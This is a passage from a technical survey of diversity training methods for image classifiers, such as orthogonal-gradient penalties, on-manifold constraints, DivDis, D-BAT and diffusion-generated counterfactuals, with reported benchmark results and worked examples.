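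If a person looked at the animals and labeled the photographs on which the coat head and the pattern head disagree, each head would match about half of the labels. The person would learn that neither head is good enough, but not which features either one uses.

### Diverse gradients as a defence

Differences that people cannot see are useful when the goal is to stop adversarial examples from *transferring* between models. An attacker who has no access to a model can craft an adversarial example on a similar one and hope that it fools both. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning the same non-robust features. They trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images with fixed targets, made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

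Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained ensembles whose members would share fewer adversarial examples. Attacks often follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so they added a penalty based on the cosine similarity between the members' loss gradients. They reported better robustness to transferred attacks. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) likewise found that ensembles with more diverse gradients were harder to fool.

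Later work concluded that the angle between gradients is not enough. The reason is visible in a Taylor expansion. Let an attacker move an input a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of model $g$. If the gradient of model $f$ is at right angles to this, the first-order change in $f$ is zero, but a second-order change remains. It can be as large as

$$\tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of $f$ can change from point to point. If $\beta$ is large, the attack can transfer anyway. *TRS* (2021) proves that low gradient similarity guarantees low transfer when the models are also smooth. In its experiments, smoothing the models around the training points worked better than limiting the gradients only at the points themselves. *LOTOS* (2024) also cites work in which diverse gradients had to be combined with smoothness.

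Orthogonal gradients offer less protection against someone who can attack all the models together. If $M$ models have orthogonal gradients of length 1, a step of length $\epsilon$ along the sum of the gradients changes every model's score by about $\epsilon/\sqrt{M}$. With three models, the attacker needs a step only 1.7 times as long as for one model.

*DVERGE* (2020) targets the features more directly. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), DVERGE's loss trains each member to classify images correctly despite non-robust features extracted from the other members. This discourages shared weaknesses. But an ensemble can become harder to fool because its members rely on different patterns that people can't see, so resistance to attacks is poor evidence that the members have learned different meanings of the label.

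### Whether such differences are meaningless

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this view, two heads that use different invisible patterns reveal real underspecification, and a model that relies on either pattern could fail where that pattern changes. Teney and colleagues are similarly willing to count understandings of a task that people may not grasp.

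Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns should count as real features. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on each version in four ways, three of which don't use labels. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images using what each network had learned, compared with networks trained on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, robust features retained 79.1% of the original accuracy and non-robust features 30.7%. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work mainly for one way of training.

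This is a good reason to doubt that the patterns carry much information about the objects in the images. It's a weaker reason to expect diversity training to avoid them, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained on labels, and DivDis and D-BAT also train on labels. The distinction between visible and invisible features may not be clear-cut either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

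Texture is arguably more meaningful than pixel-level or adversarial features, because people can see it and name it. A head that relies on the coat's texture would call a cowhide rug a cow, and a person shown the rug could understand why and decide whether to count that as a mistake. Because texture has a name, people can also write a prompt that steers a model towards it, which they couldn't do for an unnamed pattern. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt can shift vision-language models towards texture or shape, with no significant effect on accuracy.

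Much of the disagreement is about where labels get their meaning. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues write in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that tasks "are always defined by humans" rather than inherent in the data. People label cows by looking at them, so a pattern they cannot see is not what they mean by "cow", however well it predicts their labels. Showing them two such patterns doesn't help them decide what the label should cover. But if a label records whether a patient's cancer later returned, people have defined the task by an outcome, and the best predictor of that outcome might be something no doctor has noticed.

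The right visible feature to use also depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that colour or texture can be a better guide than shape for recognising traffic signs or outlining regions in medical images. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did, and that medical models relied more on colour.

Teney and colleagues' results on the Camelyon17 tissue images show that unnamed features can be useful. An ordinary classifier using features from a frozen network reached 68.4% accuracy on images from the test hospital. The best of several classifiers trained with only the orthogonality penalty reached 74.6%. The researchers chose it by its accuracy on labelled test images, so they didn't need to know which tissue features it used.

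## Restricting differences to variation found in natural data

Classifiers can easily get orthogonal input gradients by responding to changes that never occur in photographs. Teney and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this with an *on-manifold constraint*, which requires a classifier's input gradient to point along variations found in natural data.

### How the constraint works

The method first learns from unlabelled images how natural inputs vary. The simplest tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the top few of these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the projection of a gradient $v$ onto the manifold is

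$$\text{proj}(v)=UU^{\top}v.$$

PCA treats the manifold as flat. Teney and colleagues model a curved one with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They pass the gradient at an image $x$ through the layers of the VAE, replacing each layer with its linear approximation at $x$. The output shows how a small step along the gradient would change the reconstruction. A VAE reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training data, so most of the unnatural part of the gradient should disappear.

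The penalty is the squared distance between the gradient and its projection:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}(f)=\big\|\text{proj}(x,\nabla f(x))-\nabla f(x)\big\|^2.$$

For $M$ classifiers, the full loss on a training example is

$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f_m)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{indep}}}{M^2}\sum_{m,m'}\cos^2(\nabla f_m,\nabla f_{m'})+\frac{\lambda_{\text{manifold}}}{M}\sum_m\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}(f_m),$$

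where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual classification loss and the two $\lambda$s are weights.

Two optional steps follow. The first removes both penalties and keeps the classifiers different by fine-tuning each one on masked images. Each pixel stays visible only to the classifier whose gradient is largest there, and the other classifiers receive a random value from another image instead. The second step trains a new model on the pixels that the best two classifiers used, and repeats this until accuracy on a labelled validation set from a different distribution stops rising.

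### Two classifiers on a line

The classifiers $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ and $g(x)=x_1-x_2$ have orthogonal gradients but give identical answers if all the data lie on the line $x_2=0$. Projecting the gradients onto this line sets their second coordinate to zero, so $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both become $(1,0)$. Each classifier receives a penalty of 1 for the gradient component removed by the projection.

The outcome of training depends on the weights. For the scores $x_1+rx_2$ and $x_1-rx_2$, the two penalties together are, apart from a constant,

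$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{indep}}}{2}\Big(\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}\Big)^2+\lambda_{\text{manifold}}\,r^2.$$

Without the on-manifold penalty, the minimum is at $r=1$. When $\lambda_{\text{manifold}}=\lambda_{\text{indep}}$, the minimum is at $r\approx0.42$, where the squared cosine is about 0.48, so some of the false diversity remains. Once $\lambda_{\text{manifold}}$ is at least twice $\lambda_{\text{indep}}$, the minimum is at $r=0$, and both classifiers reduce to $x_1$.

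The penalty then removes a false second hypothesis but does not produce a real one, because these data vary in only one direction. If the data also varied along a third coordinate, $x_3$, that predicted the label, both penalties would be zero for the classifiers $x_1$ and $x_3$.

The penalty can also be understood as making a classifier insensitive to small unnatural changes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves a result that supports this interpretation. Adding very small random noise to an input changes the output. The fraction of the mean squared change that comes from off-manifold noise equals the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For $x_1+x_2$, both fractions are one half.

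Ordinary networks are quite sensitive to changes off the data manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports one comparison in which the fraction of the gradient along the manifold was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for one trained to resist adversarial examples. Gradients quickly became more aligned with the manifold early in training, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Models trained with an orthogonality penalty therefore have plenty of room to reduce it by differing in their off-manifold sensitivity.

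### Soft penalty or hard projection

Ross and colleagues had already proposed a stricter version in the appendix to their 2019 paper. It projects both gradients onto the manifold and computes the squared cosine between the projections. On the line, both projections are $(1,0)$ whatever $r$ is, so sensitivity to $x_2$ can't lower the loss. But unlike the soft penalty, this hard projection doesn't remove any sensitivity to $x_2$ that the classifiers already have.

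Ross and colleagues could compute the manifold's directions exactly in their curved-surface example, and there the hard version produced boundaries that differed as much as possible along the surface. With learned manifolds, Teney and colleagues found that the hard version failed completely in early experiments on networks with hidden layers, because the independence loss became too difficult to optimise. The soft version was easy to train and worked even with an imperfect model of the manifold.

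Hard projection did work with linear classifiers. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so training doesn't need second derivatives. The gradient is also the same at every input, which probably makes the optimisation easier.

### Which images define the manifold

The constraint can do harm if the unlabelled images come only from the source data, because it can then penalise the meaningful hypotheses and favour a mixture of them. In the earlier example that reduces each photograph to an animal value $a$ and a background value $b$, the source photographs all satisfy $a=b$, so a manifold learned from them would be a diagonal line. The animal classifier $2a$ and the background classifier $2b$ have gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Both gradients project to $(1,1)$ on this line, which gives each classifier a penalty of 2. The blended classifier $a+b$ has no penalty because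 its gradient, $(1,1)$, already lies along the line.

If the unlabelled data also include cows on sand and camels on grass, the points fill both dimensions and neither classifier is penalized. Real photographs also vary within each class, which would weaken the effect, but the choice of images still matters. Teney and colleagues recommend unlabelled data like those expected at test time, such as a broad collection of natural images.

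The constraint needs target data, which the gradient methods had the advantage of not needing. But it uses the target images only to learn directions of variation, so it doesn't bring back the incentive to flip outputs on them.

### Results on the collages

For the four-tile collages, Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from the training and test images together, without using labels, so that it covered all combinations of tiles. They used distances between neighbouring images to estimate that the manifold had about 23.8 dimensions, and gave both PCA and the VAE 24. For each test set, the table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of eight models, which was selected using test labels. The table omits the handwritten digits, on which every version scored above 96%, but the average includes them.

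| Training | House numbers | Clothing | Everyday objects | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality alone (squared cosine) | 50.4 | about 52 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| With on-manifold penalty, PCA | 69.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| With on-manifold penalty, VAE | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| VAE and fine-tuning | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| VAE, fine-tuning and combined models | 92.3 | 80.8 | 68.5 | 85.4 |
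| Trained on that tile's signal alone | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

Plots of the constrained models' gradients showed whole regions of the image instead of isolated pixels. The network was not built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, so this structure came from the natural images. Fine-tuning made a large further difference, particularly on clothing.

Between 4 and 24 models gave good results, and accuracy fell with more than 24. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' point that data with $D$ dimensions can support at most $D$ locally independent models. However, the agreement with the estimated dimension is weaker evidence than it seems, because the VAE had 24 latent dimensions, so its projections at any image could span at most 24 directions, whatever the true dimension of the data.

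### Tumour images from unseen hospitals

The tissue images in Camelyon17 are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which features should differ. Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the 1,024 features that a frozen pretrained network extracts from each image. They estimated that these features vary in about 12 dimensions. They trained 10 or 12 classifiers in each run (the paper gives both numbers). The table shows the best classifier's accuracy on images from the test hospital under oracle selection, averaged over six runs.

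| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.4 |
| Orthogonality alone | 74.6 |
| VAE, hard projection | 76.3 |
| PCA, soft penalty | 79.0 |
| VAE, soft penalty | 80.3 |
| PCA, hard projection | 81.6 |
| PCA, hard projection, fine-tuning and combined models | 82.5 |

Oracle selection alone can't explain the gain from the manifold, because the classifiers trained with only orthogonality were selected the same way. The last two steps added only 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. These results are for the first of ten pretrained networks. With the other nine, the full method's gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points.

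The penalties produced a wide range of classifiers, some better than those trained without them and some worse. Accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not distinguish the better classifiers from the worse ones, and the best classifier for the validation hospital was usually not the best for the test hospital. But choosing well may take few labels. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on them correlated 99.87% with accuracy on the test set.

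A simple interpretation of PCA's success here is that the method comes close to a systematic search through the main ways in which the features vary. The experiment used as many components as classifiers, and if a dozen weight vectors have orthogonal projections in a space of a dozen dimensions, the projections together cover every direction in that space. A dozen orthogonal vectors cover very little of the full 1,024-dimensional space.

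### Questions about pictures

This difference in dimensions matters even more in the third experiment, which used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The models received 2,048 numbers describing each image, but the first 168 PCA components captured 85% of the variance, leaving 1,880 dimensions in which the images vary little. Three models need only two spare dimensions to make their gradients orthogonal while sharing the same useful part, so the independence loss alone put little pressure on them to learn new features.

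The table gives accuracy in per cent on yes/no questions. The last two columns come from a version of the benchmark that separates common from rare answers, and each figure is for the best model in the set.

| Training | Models | Standard validation | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Orthogonality alone | 3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| With on-manifold constraint | 3 | 68.7 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
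| Plain | 16 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| Orthogonality alone | 16 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| With on-manifold constraint | 16 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 71.5 |

Teney and colleagues also compared which regions of the photographs the models relied on. For three models, the average rank correlation between their importance maps was 0.68 with plain training, 0.57 with orthogonality alone and 0.59 with both orthogonality and the constraint. Orthogonality alone made the models rely on different regions, slightly more so than the full method, but barely improved accuracy on rare answers, so different importance maps are not good evidence of better features.

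The gains also did not carry over to the full dataset, where answers are not limited to yes and no. The best of three plain models was 35.6% accurate on rare answers, while two versions of the constrained method scored 35.2% and 33.8%. The models still differed in ways a person could follow. When asked which piece of furniture a book was on, one correctly answered "bed" and two answered "nightstand".

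### Weighting directions by how much the data vary

A projection has to treat each PCA direction as either natural or unnatural. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023) avoid this choice in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*. Their training loss pushes the gradients of different networks apart, most strongly in the directions in which the data vary most.

They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both clean images and images corrupted with noise, blur and similar defects. On the corrupted images, independently trained networks reached 78.1% accuracy, and networks trained with the unweighted penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 78.2%. Weighting the penalty by variance raised accuracy to 80.5%, but on clean images the weighted version scored 96.1%, compared with 96.3% for independent training. Mixing the weighted and unweighted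 penalties gave 79.1% on corrupted images and 96.4% on clean ones.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that networks trained with equal pushing also rely on low-variance features, which corruption easily disturbs. The small loss on clean images suggests that these features can still carry some information about the label.

### Disagreement on generated images

Natural variation can also come from the images on which classifiers must disagree. DivDis and D-BAT need target photographs with new combinations of features, such as cows on sand, and these may be hard to collect. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) generated such images with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones.

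The experiments used two datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. In ColorDSprites, which contains simple figures, these features were colour, orientation, scale and shape. In UTKFace, which contains photographs of faces, they were ethnicity, gender and age. The diffusion model learned only from images in which these features matched, but some of its samples combined them in new ways, such as a green heart, or a girl when all the children in the training images were boys.

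The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to fit the real labels while differing on the generated images. They tried five measures of difference: DivDis's mutual information, cross-entropy between predictions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, and L1 and L2 distance from the ensemble's average. They counted a network as using the feature that gave it the highest accuracy when only that feature determined the label. Without a diversity term, all 100 networks used colour on one dataset and ethnicity on the other.

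The table shows how many of the 100 networks used some other feature, with generated images and with real images that had new combinations. The accuracy columns give averages on ordinary validation data for the runs with generated images.

| Measure of difference | Not colour, generated | Not colour, real | Accuracy (%) | Not ethnicity, generated | Not ethnicity, real | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
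| Mutual information | 6 | 9 | 90.4 | 2 | 8 | 88.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 11 | 10 | 80.3 | 1 | 19 | 89.7 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 25 | 32 | 61.8 | 46 | 41 | 58.8 |
| L1 distance | 21 | 33 | 67.6 | 38 | 37 | 65.5 |
| L2 distance | 22 | 22 | 69.5 | 41 | 38 | 65.9 |

Scimeca and colleagues report that the ensembles' measured diversity was within 5% of what real images produced. But the diversity measures that moved most networks away from the dominant feature also greatly reduced accuracy. All the features agree on this validation data, so a network that uses any one of them well should score highly. An average accuracy of 58.8% on a two-class task means that many networks use none of them reliably. Such a network still counts as using another feature if its accuracy is slightly higher on that feature. Some of the reported shift is therefore probably noise.

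*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), a fuller version of the work, calls the method DiffDiv. It adds CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and uses only 3,000 generated images per dataset. Accuracy fell less on the first two datasets, and fewer networks changed features. With generated images, at most 11% of networks moved away from colour, 23% from ethnicity and 9% from pale skin in CelebA, compared with at most 16%, 38% and 14% with real images. Mutual information on generated images moved no networks in CelebA.

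Generated images are useful only if the diffusion model's training stops at the right time. A perfect model of the cow and camel source data, for example, would never generate a cow in the desert. Scimeca and colleagues describe three stages of training. At first the samples contain many new combinations but don't look like the data. Later they look more realistic and some new combinations remain. Finally the model reproduces its training data almost perfectly and the new combinations largely disappear.

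They suggest choosing the stopping point based on both the ensemble's diversity and validation accuracy. Diversity is a risky guide, though, because meaningless differences can also raise it. They also chose the weight of the diversity term using real images in which the features were not correlated, so the method still relied on some such data.

Generated images may also share small artefacts that real images lack. A network could then flip its answers on generated images and still use colour on real ones. This may partly explain why most networks kept using the dominant feature, although most also did so when the images they were trained to disagree on were real.

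Other work casts doubt on how well diffusion models recombine features. In *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) studied models that generate images with requested attributes. The models failed to treat the attributes as independent even when the training data contained every combination, and the problem was much worse when some combinations were missing.

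### Filtering images or using hard examples

Several later methods check generated images before using them. *DDB* (Parast and colleagues, 2025) generates images that break a spurious correlation, uses an ordinary model's predictions to help remove unsuitable ones, and retrains that model on the rest. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person or a reference network compares original images with altered versions and selects which altered ones to include in training. The experiments include a control that accepts or rejects images at random, to separate the effect of this selection from that of having more images.

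Newer generators make such judgements easier by changing one thing at a time. The method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) moves a single component of an image's representation to the edge of the range found in real data, then turns the result back into an image. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also aims to produce altered images that stay on the manifold. These methods correct or explain a single model, but one could also use their images to test whether two hypotheses differ on a feature that people recognise.

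In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) train models to disagree on the hardest examples in the training set instead of on generated images. This made the approach practical on ImageNet. An ensemble of 50 of these models scored 50.6% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, compared with 38.8% for 50 independently trained models.

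However, using natural images does not guarantee meaningful disagreement. One ensemble of five models that Rubinstein and colleagues selected for detecting corrupted images gave an average of 5.00 different answers per image on ordinary validation photographs. At most one of five different answers can be correct, so the models' average accuracy was at most 20%. Other disagreements were easier to interpret. For example, one answer for a drawing labeled "cowboy hat" was "comic book", which describes the drawing's style.

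### Natural variation that is irrelevant to the label

Lighting, camera angle and the colour of a tissue stain vary in real images, so a manifold learned from those images includes this variation. Two tumour classifiers could satisfy the constraint if one relied on cell structure and the other on stain. If stain accounts for much of the variation, PCA will rank it among the top components.

Such variation can also predict the label. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses tissue images in which benign and malignant samples tend to come from different hospitals. Any visible trace of the hospital is then both natural and predictive, so the constraint does not stop a classifier from using it.

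Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from a smaller *signal manifold*, which contains only variation that carries information about the label. If cats and dogs appear equally often on every background, only the animal is signal. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold. But this distinction depends on the labels, so it can't remove a nuisance signal that predicts them in the source data, such as the hospital's stain.

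The constraint doesn't exclude every invisible pattern either. In the earlier example of 10,000 independently varying pixels, the class averages along the predictive direction are $+2$ and $-2$, and the random variation has variance 1. The total variance in that direction is $1+2^2=5$, compared with 1 in every other direction, so PCA would keep it first even though nobody could see the pattern. In real photographs, larger variations such as lighting could come before it.

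### Rare features that the manifold leaves out

A learned manifold can also exclude a feature that is rare but important. Suppose 1% of tissue images contain a small sign of disease that shifts one coordinate by 3 units. The resulting variance is $0.01\cdot0.99\cdot3^2\approx0.09$. If ordinary differences in brightness have a variance of 1, PCA may well drop the sign of disease and keep the brightness. A classifier that relied on the sign would then be penalized for an unnatural gradient, even though the sign was decisive in the few images that contained it. A VAE can also miss the sign, because failing to reconstruct a small detail in 1% of images adds little to its training loss.

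Keeping more components would recover rare features but also give classifiers more unimportant directions in which to differ. The variance alone doesn't show how many to keep. For GQA, Teney and colleagues chose 168 because that number gave the best performance.

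## Pretrained features and the choice of architecture

The on-manifold constraint relies on a separate model of how natural images vary. A pretrained network provides some of the same information because it learned its features from many photographs. Heads added to this network can differ only in how they use its features. Whether those differences are meaningful depends on which features the heads receive, how prominent each feature is, and whether diversity training can change the features.

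### What a frozen extractor filters out

An extractor is *frozen* if training changes only the heads. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$ and $g$ for a head. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the whole classifier is

$$\nabla_x\, g(\phi(x)) = J_\phi(x)^{\top}\,\nabla g(\phi(x)),$$

where $J_\phi(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which a ResNet-50 reduces to 2,048 features. Near any given photograph, the heads can therefore respond to at most 2,048 independent directions of pixel change between them. They also can't each pick a pixel of their own, as the classifiers on the collages did. Teney and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that a ResNet averages each feature over the whole image before the heads receive it, so the heads' gradients can differ between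 kinds of feature but not between positions.

This filter still leaves plenty of room for meaningless differences. The image features for GQA had 2,048 dimensions, and networks trained on labels learn predictive patterns that people can't see. Freezing a network preserves those patterns.

The extractor also affects which features a head learns first. Suppose it outputs three numbers, $4a$, $b$ and $0.1p$, where $a$ is the animal, $b$ the background and $p$ an invisible pixel pattern. Each of $a$, $b$ and $p$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in the source data. A linear head starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the usual logistic loss. The step changes the three weights in proportion to 4, 1 and 0.1. Each weight then multiplies its own feature, so the contributions to the score are in the ratio

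$$16 : 1 : 0.01.$$

The animal supplies 94% of the score. A second head that has to disagree with this one will learn to use the background much more easily than the pattern, because the background's contribution grows 100 times as fast. If the extractor had output $0.1a$, $b$ and $4p$ instead, the same labels and the same diversity loss would have favoured the pattern and the background.

A pretrained extractor does not remove simplicity bias, however. In their 2022 paper, Teney and colleagues repeated the collage experiment on features from a frozen ResNet-18. A classifier trained on the everyday objects alone reached 89.9%, up from 68.6% on raw pixels, though the images were also sharper. But when all four tiles predicted the label, an ordinary classifier still used only the handwritten digit. It scored about 50% on the other three tiles and averaged 62.6% over the four test sets. In one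 configuration, the orthogonality penalty alone raised this average to 66.3%, while adding the on-manifold constraint raised it above 85%. The features were 8,192 numbers from a middle layer (128 channels at each of 64 positions), so the classifiers had many ways to make their gradients orthogonal.

### Frozen, shared and separate networks

In experiments on photographs, Teney and colleagues (2021) attached many small heads to a pretrained ResNet. One dataset shows people doing six activities, with different surroundings in training and testing, such as rock and ice for climbing. With a frozen ResNet-50, the best of 64 independently trained heads scored 64.9%, and the best of 64 heads trained with the gradient penalty scored 67.1%. Two ordinary regularisers, which don't encourage the heads to differ, each reached 67.0%, so it's unclear whether diversity caused the gain.

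A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then picked the head that was most accurate on paintings. They tested this head, without further training, on finding horses and people in another photo collection. Its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.746 for a head chosen the same way from an independently trained set. No other regulariser got above 0.763. The chosen head's advantage therefore carried over to images that had played no part in choosing it.

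In DivDis, the extractor trains together with the heads, so both the classification loss and the diversity loss can change the features. D-BAT uses separate networks for which pretrained weights are only a starting point, so the second network can learn features that the first never computes.

### Copying one feature into two channels

As Teney and colleagues warned in 2022, the gradient penalty stops working if the extractor can train with the heads. Suppose the extractor has two output channels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and each head reads one of them. The heads' gradients with respect to the channels are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the penalty is zero whatever the channels contain. With a frozen extractor that outputs $z_1=b$ and $z_2=a$, one head uses the background and the other uses the animal. A trainable extractor can instead set

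$$z_1=z_2=b.$$

Both heads then fit the source labels and give identical answers on every photograph, and the penalty is still zero. Copying the background is also probably easier than learning to recognise the animal.

Rescaling can also shrink the plain dot product without changing any prediction. If the extractor multiplies its outputs by 10 and the heads divide their weights by 10, the dot product falls to a hundredth of its value. This rescaling doesn't change the squared cosine, but copying can still lower it. Measuring gradients at the pixels would reveal a copy, since both heads would have the same pixel gradient. However, it would again let classifiers differ in isolated pixel noise.

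Lee and colleagues found that the gradient method failed on the collages when the classifiers shared weights. Sixteen classifiers on a shared network scored 50.8% on house numbers, 50.3% on clothing and 50.2% on everyday objects, and 32 did no better. The original paper's 16 separate networks had scored 72.1%, 64.6% and 58.4%. The shared network's small size doesn't explain the failure, because it had 3,904 parameters and DivDis beat chance on all three tiles with 3,496. Copying would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause.

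The gradient penalty can fail even when the heads don't share a feature extractor. Pagliardini and colleagues tested it with two heads on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, where the upper digit was the simpler cue. The heads failed to learn the lower digit well without losing accuracy, whether they shared a small convolutional extractor or read the pixels directly. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that more heads might have helped. They also tried an older method by Saito and colleagues that penalises similarity between two heads' weights, but none of four penalty strengths gave a model that transferred to the target data. They point out that two heads with a shared extractor could satisfy this penalty too while relying on the same information.

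Copying a feature cannot satisfy a diversity loss on predictions, because two heads that read copies of the same feature always agree, and both DivDis and D-BAT penalise agreement. The heads in DivDis can therefore share a feature extractor without this problem.

A trainable extractor could make flipped outputs easier to learn. A frozen extractor's features might only weakly indicate whether a photograph comes from the target data. If the extractor is trainable, DivDis's diversity loss can strengthen that signal until a head can use it to flip its outputs. D-BAT's separate networks can do the same. Freezing the extractor keeps the signal from getting stronger, though a head can still use whatever signal is already there.

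### Ten starting points compared

Benoit and colleagues tested how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the network they start from. They used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Some networks started from random weights, and others had been pretrained on ImageNet, either with its labels or by *self-supervised* methods, which don't use labels. Masked autoencoding (MAE) trains a network to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. DINO, SwAV, SimCLRv2 and MoCo-v2 train a network to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same image.

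The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and ordinary accuracy on Office-Home, as percentages averaged over three runs. The D-BAT columns show the accuracy of the second model, and the DivDis columns show the accuracy of the better of two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
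| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, labels and adversarial examples | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
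| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ViT-B/16, labels | 33.1 | 57.1 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

The best network beat the second-best by between 10.6 and 21.1 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset. With both methods, the ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled data did best on Waterbirds-CC, and the vision transformer pretrained on labelled data did best on Office-Home. With DivDis, that transformer scored only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC, less than it did after ordinary training.

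ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the pretrained networks performed in these comparisons. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the MAE transformer was the most accurate of them, but it was well behind the best network in all four comparisons. DINO ranked third on ImageNet but failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. DINO's features can't be the whole reason, because from the same starting weights D-BAT reached 61.6% on Office-Home and ordinary training reached 55.5%. Something must have gone wrong in DivDis's joint training. The diversity loss may have damaged the shared features, but Benoit and colleagues do not identify the cause.

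The six ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, so they show the effect of pretraining more clearly. On Waterbirds-CC, pretraining with labels beat every self-supervised method by more than 20 points. One plausible reason is that ImageNet's labels name the main object in each photograph, and dozens of them are kinds of bird, so a network trained on them learns features that make birds easy to identify. Adding adversarial examples to labelled pretraining should make the network rely less on patterns people can't see, but it gave worse results than labels alone. The adversarial changes were very small, so this is a weak test of whether removing such patterns helps.

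The gaps on Office-Home are weaker evidence about diversity, because most of the variation there comes from how well each network already recognises household objects. D-BAT's second model beat ordinary training by at most 6.1 points for any network, and DivDis did worse than ordinary training for six of the eight pretrained networks. On Waterbirds-CC, by contrast, D-BAT's second model gained 43.6 points over ordinary training with MAE and 37.6 with the labelled ResNet-50, but only 0.5 with MoCo-v2.

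Other details of training matter too. DivDis's 70.5% with the labelled ResNet-50 is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's image augmentation and used a different version of Waterbirds to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. Some results also varied greatly between runs, such as those for DivDis with SwAV, which had a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

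All eight networks were pretrained on ImageNet alone. Newer encoders are often trained on captioned images and differ widely in how much they rely on shape, so this ranking is not much help in choosing among them.

### Changing only the target data

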